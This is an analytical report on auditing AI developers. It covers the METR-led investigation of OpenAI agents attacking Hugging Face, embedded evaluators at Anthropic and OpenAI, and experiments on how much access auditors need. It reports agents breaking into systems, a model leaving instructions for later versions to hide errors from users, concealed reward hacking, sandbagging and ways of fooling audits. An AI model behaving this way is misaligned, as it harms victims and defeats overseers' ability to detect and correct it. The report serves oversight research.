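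They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure is of little use to readers because the report does not list the judgment calls. Nobody outside can tell whether those calls meant softening an adjective or moving an awkward finding from the summary to a footnote. OpenAI's power to decide whom to invite next time was enough to have this effect, even without a threat.

### The critics and the reply

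Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the investigation as evidence that auditors' authority is still unresolved. They point to the three researchers, the six days, the seven agreed questions, the missing model and the redaction right. Writing in November 2026, they call it the only external investigation of the incident, although OpenAI says it also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California law.

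Some critics go further and say that nobody should call the report independent. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the records and tools, and could edit the result. It also got good publicity for inviting outsiders in. These critics think the investigators did honest work with what they had, and they blame OpenAI for setting these terms and the lack of any law to stop it.

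The investigators respond that OpenAI kept giving them more access when they asked. They began with about 80 transcripts, had about 285 by the end of the first visit and finished with about 1,300. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. It also raised their rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. When the models' safety filters interfered with the analysis of hacking transcripts, OpenAI gave the investigators a version without those filters.

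They also think arriving early was very valuable. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, so they could question researchers who were working on the incident and ask for data before the company had settled on its account of the incident. Their findings partly informed OpenAI's report. A regulator that first needed a court order might have arrived months later.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a broader set of records. They offered to continue without those records if they could publish a description of the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full request would need substantial extra time. It supplied most of what they wanted only after the tracing test had shown how little the first transcripts covered. The right to publish the limits of their evidence may have helped the investigators, because without the additional records they would have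 reported that OpenAI's data covered less than a third of the activity.

OpenAI's cooperation is good evidence of how it behaved on this occasion, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. If OpenAI had refused the third visit, the investigators could only have published a weaker report with a warning on it. The company would have been somewhat embarrassed, since it had already announced that it would work with METR, but it would not have lost permission to sell a product, as Volkswagen did when it could not explain its emissions. OpenAI's later contracts with outside evaluators set new terms for access, but in August 2026 the investigators had only this agreement to rely on.

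### The access METR had asked for

In July, while details of the attack were still coming out, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR wanted developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. METR asked for more than the investigators of the attack received a few weeks later.

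| What METR said investigators need | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July; one transcript from the weeks before |
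| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, and further work on the report elsewhere |

METR had said that a narrow first investigation could quickly give the public the basic facts, and the August report did that well. But the report could not explain why the agents behaved as they did. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. Examining that training was outside the investigation's scope. Its role affects whether OpenAI's remedies will work. Better monitoring might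 catch the next such group, but if training taught agents to behave this way, new models could go on doing it.

To find the cause, investigators would need to run the research model and search its training data, the two things a developer has most reason to guard. OpenAI redacted information about the model's training, among other details. Investigators could do this work on the company's premises, much as they did with the transcripts, but they would still learn more about OpenAI's methods.

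The attack on Hugging Face also left evidence that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face had its own logs, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and published a technical account on 29 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), that account includes lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's account is almost all text and omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. When the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, no outside victim had a second set of records, and the investigators did not have permission to investigate that break-in.

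## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask its staff for every set of records. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for much longer, with access similar to an employee's. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements. Anthropic's, with METR, fits that description fairly closely, while OpenAI's are narrower than its chief executive had promised.

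### From the September pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed embedded evaluators as a way for companies to check that their rivals were slowing down too. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), each company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day.

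On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that nobody can enforce it in court. It also commits companies to less than Amodei asked for. A company could probably satisfy it by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, without giving anyone a desk or a staff login.

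The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both developers had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

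OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to admit these groups and he thinks it chose good ones.

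### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is its only member so far.

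OpenAI gave each of its assessors a separate subject.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
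- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience.

Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic. It also draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, and on Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

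| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | For the first stage, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
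| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No approval needed | Two reports, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
| What the developer may remove | Narrowly defined categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
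| What the evaluator may say about it | METR may dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The biggest practical difference is how the evaluators can find things out. METR's staff at Anthropic can hear about a problem in conversation and then look for the records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without Slack, assessors may not know which other documents to request, even if they can study every document they ask for.

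OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. A cautious start is reasonable because the company has never let outsiders do this before and a staff chat system contains much that is unrelated to safety. But the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, since employees don't need permission for each conversation with a colleague.

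### Whether the developer has a veto

Under Anthropic's first tier, SecureBio cannot publish its review without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic did let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and says it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after this one.

Anthropic has no such power over METR's conclusions, but its redactions can leave a conclusion with little published evidence to support it. Two reports on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November illustrate this. METR produced them under an earlier agreement, separate from the embedded programme, that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

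For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

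METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. It's a good argument, because the speed of progress is the risk METR was assessing. But readers who want to know whether "twice as fast" is right have to trust METR, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

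The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

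Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed this without seeing both versions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR include the private figures.

The October arrangement should leave Anthropic less room to redact, but how much less depends on which categories of information it can still remove. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, Anthropic would have to leave most of the evidence about the pace of research in a future report. If it can also remove anything that might help a competitor, the new terms may differ little from the old ones in practice.

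Even the old terms were better than those METR had accepted earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Under a redaction right, by contrast, a fact stays in unless the company objects, and METR can tell readers about the objection.

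Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a separate rule for publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring tool for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a written assurance or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the tool's logs. Otherwise Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to give an assurance and explain how that limits its conclusions. So although OpenAI can't veto Apollo's conclusions for being unfavourable, it can stop Apollo from publishing facts that Apollo knows only from staff.

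The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating hearsay, and a good auditor would look for confirmation anyway. A signed statement also lets readers hold OpenAI accountable if it turns out to be false, but it is still the developer's own claim. The rule is most restrictive where records are missing, which is where an auditor most needs witnesses.

### Why Apollo wants to examine training

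Before these programmes, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving evaluators early versions of models so that they could apply their own methods. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' awareness of being evaluated weakens such tests, so evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

Problems can also arise well before there is a final version to test. Training may reward a model for deceiving its developer, and a model may cause harm while only company staff are using it. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. Tests of released models would not have covered the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

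Apollo will therefore assess four claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's control.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second resembles an ordinary test of a model. To check the first, Apollo needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and to check the third, it needs records of what models have done inside the company, none of which it could get by prompting a finished model.

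OpenAI's staff could do all this themselves, and Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. It still argues for using outsiders, because spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building one. Developers do not compete on those skills, so one outside group could develop them and work for several companies. Apollo also argues that an outsider could examine secret material and publish only its conclusion. It acknowledges that a group could spread its work across companies only if outside assessment became normal.

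Apollo does this work, so it stands to benefit from the argument, but the point about training holds no matter who does the checking. Publishing only the conclusion is harder to defend because, although it protects the developer's secrets, it leaves readers no way to tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

### How much six people can check

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the many internal reviews, training records and incident reports that come with employee-level access. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell objects that those banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff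 and decades of established procedure.

Small teams have found problems when investigating a narrow question. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In March, one METR employee had done the same at Anthropic, also in three weeks. Six people with longer access could do a lot of this work.

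These exercises could succeed by finding one flaw. A statement that a company follows its safety commitments is much harder to support, since a breach may be in a part of the company that nobody examined. Krell, who has seen the same pattern in security audits, says that two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach. Six people are enough to investigate particular claims, but a clean report from them would be weak evidence about the rest of the company. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

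Where evaluators look matters as much as how many of them there are. At OpenAI, METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches, but only within one training run. If a model had learned to deceive during a smaller run, METR could search the largest run thoroughly and still miss the deception.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially.

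METR meets that test better than most auditors do. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Although METR does not need Anthropic's money, it could not examine anything at the company without its goodwill.

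Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to a regulator.

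The objection about revocable authority is the stronger of the two. Friendships may make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass people, but they may also make staff more willing to talk, and nearly everyone with the necessary expertise has friends at AI companies. METR's November reports are also some evidence against Gyges, who wrote in September. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have pointed out that the private risk report was less reassuring than the public one. But METR could compare the two only because Anthropic let it read the private version, and Anthropic can withdraw that access unless a law makes embedding compulsory.

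Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He says Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to judge the result. Anthropic is also working with a commercial firm, Accenture's AI business Faculty, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended.

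The risk of theft gives developers a fair reason to be selective about evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could insist on strict security without choosing the auditor. For example, a regulator could approve a list of secure evaluators and assign one to each company.

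### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors, it confirmed that it had fired three members of its safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which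 he denies. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could now expect the same treatment.

OpenAI gives a different account of the firings. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as reported in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 9 October its research leaders said that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust going beyond what the three had described in their open letter. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also repeats the commitment to embed outside assessors.

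Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to auditors can still pass on something the company had told him to withhold. Employers often have good reason to keep such details private, but other employees then have to decide what to tell an assessor without knowing what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong, and cautious ones will say less than the rules allow.

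OpenAI's list of approved staff offers some protection, since the company can hardly object to a conversation with someone on it. But the list leaves open what that person may say. If Korbak's account is accurate, being the official contact did not protect him.

The rule on written assurances could make this worse. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something it heard from an employee, the question may reveal who said it, especially if only a few approved people knew. The employee is not a party to the contract between Apollo and OpenAI, and usually could not rely on it after being dismissed. Private interviews, which METR proposed in October, would help only if the company could not work out afterwards who said what.

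Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR as colleagues, which is a better starting point because an employee who answers METR's questions can point to that instruction. But Anthropic could withdraw or reinterpret it.

After OpenAI announced its assessors in November, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job.

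### Anthropic's refusal of a British test

Three days before Amodei's pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. The article gives no reason. Anthropic may have had a good one, such as too little time or a security concern, but the tests were voluntary, so it did not need one.

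On the same day, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, apparently METR. So the company was accepting one outside evaluator while turning down another, the British institute, which belongs to a government. Semafor reports fears in the UK that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

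The Accord that Anthropic signed later that month might not have changed the outcome, since a company can work with independent evaluators and still refuse a particular one. By November the institute was testing Anthropic's models again, including the one underlying Fable 5.2.

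## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated access with their evaluators, and both sides had an obvious interest in the result. Experiments can give them better evidence to argue from. Researchers give an auditor limited access to models whose faults they already know, and check whether it finds them. They mostly use models they built or downloaded, so no developer can refuse them access. As a result, though, most of the models are much weaker than the ones METR is examining at Anthropic.

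Sarah Cen, who co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, has since worked with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho to measure how much auditors need beyond black-box access. Goyal and colleagues vary access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power together, because a developer that refuses one may agree to more of another.

### How the experiment works

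The researchers start with a question whose answer they know, such as whether a particular reply is a lie. They then use a small neural network, called a probe, in place of the auditor. They give the probe whatever information the auditor may see, train it on labelled examples, and score it on new ones.

Each level of access includes the ones below it. At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds measures of the model's confidence, such as the probabilities it gave to the words in its reply. Higher levels add the activations in the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the input and the output. The researchers reveal these activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

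The researchers train a probe for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, repeating each combination 64 times with different random choices. They can then draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to the query axis, for example, extra queries make no difference.

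A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so the scores show the least that an auditor could achieve. "Computing power" here means the number of adjustable values in the probe, which never exceeds about 200,000, so the experiment doesn't show how much computing an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack needs.

### Measuring fairness

One of the three tasks is to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a hiring program recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points, or 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no), with gaps of different sizes, on artificial data with five features. The auditor used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

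For all but the smallest probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the outputs alone gave an accurate estimate. This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is that a small sample may be unrepresentative.

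An auditor who is short of test cases might do better to ask for control over how they are generated. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies audits in which the model's owner does most of the evaluation and the auditor checks it. An auditor who draws random cases from a real population needs a number proportional to 1/*g*² to detect a difference of size *g*, but a number proportional to 1/*g* is enough if the auditor can choose the random numbers that a test-case generator uses. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.05 would take 400 cases with the first method and 20 with the second.

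### Detecting swapped answers

A fairness estimate is only as reliable as the answers it is based on, which the developer supplies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how a developer can exploit this to pass a black-box audit. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice if the developer received a query about one input and returned the model's answer to another. For example, if the auditor asked about a job applicant whom the model would reject, the developer might return its answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept. The researchers always chose a substitute that resembled the original input but had the opposite answer, and they usually matched the model's confidence too.

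They evaluated the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each probe gives every answer a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen swapped answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.0.

When the auditor saw only outputs, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it, so to detect the swap the auditor would have to know the model well enough to predict its answers.

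Access to the model's internals improved results. On average, the raw confidence score added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. Extra queries also helped, up to about 100 per model. Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.69, though it includes probes that used just one query per model.

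Careless cheating would be much easier to catch. When the researchers chose the substitute only for its closeness to the original input, the raw confidence score was enough for near-perfect detection.

The developer in this experiment swapped the input but reported the internals truthfully. Faking several layers of activations so that they are consistent with each other is harder than changing a yes to a no, but an auditor would still need a way to check that the internals are real.

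Both tasks used tiny models with artificial data, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a commercial chatbot. The reasons behind them are more likely to apply to one. An outside auditor can also observe the averages of a large model's outputs, and a one-word answer from a large model gives just as little evidence of where it came from.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are their sizes in billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe is given the question and the reply but not the instruction. For example, Llama confirmed that Bishkek is a city when told to be honest, but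 called it a type of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model normally gets that statement right.

The table gives the average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
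| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Access to a single hidden layer made more difference than a thirtyfold increase in the number of transcripts. Computing power made little difference, since a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

### A bargain between an auditor and a developer

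Suppose an auditor wants to check how often a model lies, and asks for 3,000 transcripts with all the hidden layers. The developer refuses to share the layers because they might help a competitor copy the model, and offers the transcripts with word probabilities instead. If the auditor accepts, it gets an AUROC of 0.90, which means it ranks an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie in about one comparison out of ten.

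The auditor could instead ask for 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, which gives 0.92. This might suit a developer that worries more about privacy than about copying, because it would hand over far fewer conversations. With 300 transcripts, the same layer gives 0.95, which is higher than the experiment's score for any number of transcripts without a layer. If the developer agrees to both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rises to 0.98, and the auditor gets only about one comparison in fifty wrong.

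The auditor has little reason to insist on the deeper layers, since each added 0.01 or less on average. The developer could also protect itself by sharing only a summary of a layer. Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over each reply, compressed the result to 256 numbers, and gave the probes only those numbers. A developer could do the same if the auditor had a way to check that the summary was genuine.

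However, the rate of exchange depends on the model.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities | 100 transcripts with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 70B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.88 | 0.98 |

An auditor should accept the transcripts for Mistral but insist on access to the layer for Qwen. Finding this out required full access to each model and the correct label for every reply. An outside auditor has neither before negotiations start, so the developer may be the only party that knows how useful its offer is. A law that fixed one level of access for every model would give some auditors more than they needed and others too little.

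A detector with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms. If a model lies once in every 100 replies, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies would catch 95 lies and flag 495 honest replies out of 10,000. Lies made up roughly 40% to 60% of the replies in the experiment, so the researchers did not face this problem, but an auditor searching a developer's logs probably would.

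### Lies of a kind the auditor has not seen

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the user announces a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In the second, the user also has a harmful purpose, and the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from its usual one. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character. With the most transcripts and all the hidden layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

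More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama scored 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with every hidden layer. With every hidden layer, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies, from about 0.70 to 0.67. But when Qwen denied knowing something, access to all the layers raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87.

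The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lies themselves. For Llama, the drop was smallest on lies about the model's character, where the hidden instruction can also tell the model to lie. If the probes did learn to recognise such instructions, extra access and data would fit them more closely to one situation and make them less useful elsewhere.

The 0.98 applies only to lies like those in the training examples, and auditors usually worry more about lies that nobody has labelled yet. An auditor would probably gain more from a few examples each of many kinds of lie than from thousands of one kind. A different method might make better use of hidden layers to catch new lies, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless for this, but an auditor who cites the 0.98 to justify asking for them is overstating the case.

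### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group hides something in a model, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with four teams in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that training had taught the model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

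Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, did not.

The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data, and a team that can search the data may not need the weights. Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure might also have been partly due to who was on it.

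One technique from the game makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Information that the model was trained to withhold in its replies may appear in these messages. The auditor needs control over the input format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, but doesn't need access to the weights.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added the risk of accusing an innocent model, which the teams in that game did not face. The UK AI Security Institute led the work, with researchers from Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. It is a serious problem for safety tests, because a model that hides its hacking ability will look safe.

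For the main game, a red team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team could read test transcripts, question the models and use probes that look for signs of deception in the activations. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each innocent model was sandbagging. It also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging.

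The blue team had access to the internals but still did worse than random guessing would on average. The probes pointed to deception in a sandbagging model, and the team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them more. But the harmless habits also triggered the probes, and the team couldn't tell the true detections from the false ones.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, which revealed much more. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability on that test. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team became less sure about the other sandbagger, which it had rightly suspected before, and it classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train the other sandbagger on the test that model was failing,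 and it never trained one of the models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected the team's mistakes about those two models.

Training sometimes improved the innocent models as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability. For many safety questions this doesn't matter. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can write malicious code can train it on a few correct solutions, test it again and report the higher score, without deciding whether the model underperformed on purpose the first time. The blue team got its correct solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but an auditor of the strongest model available would have to find people to write them.

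The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so its results can't be used to estimate how often auditors would fail in general. The red team also trained the models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that started sandbagging without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, for instance if it discussed the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also be harder to correct by training.

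### AI agents as auditors

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia in policy discussions, and not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

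| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
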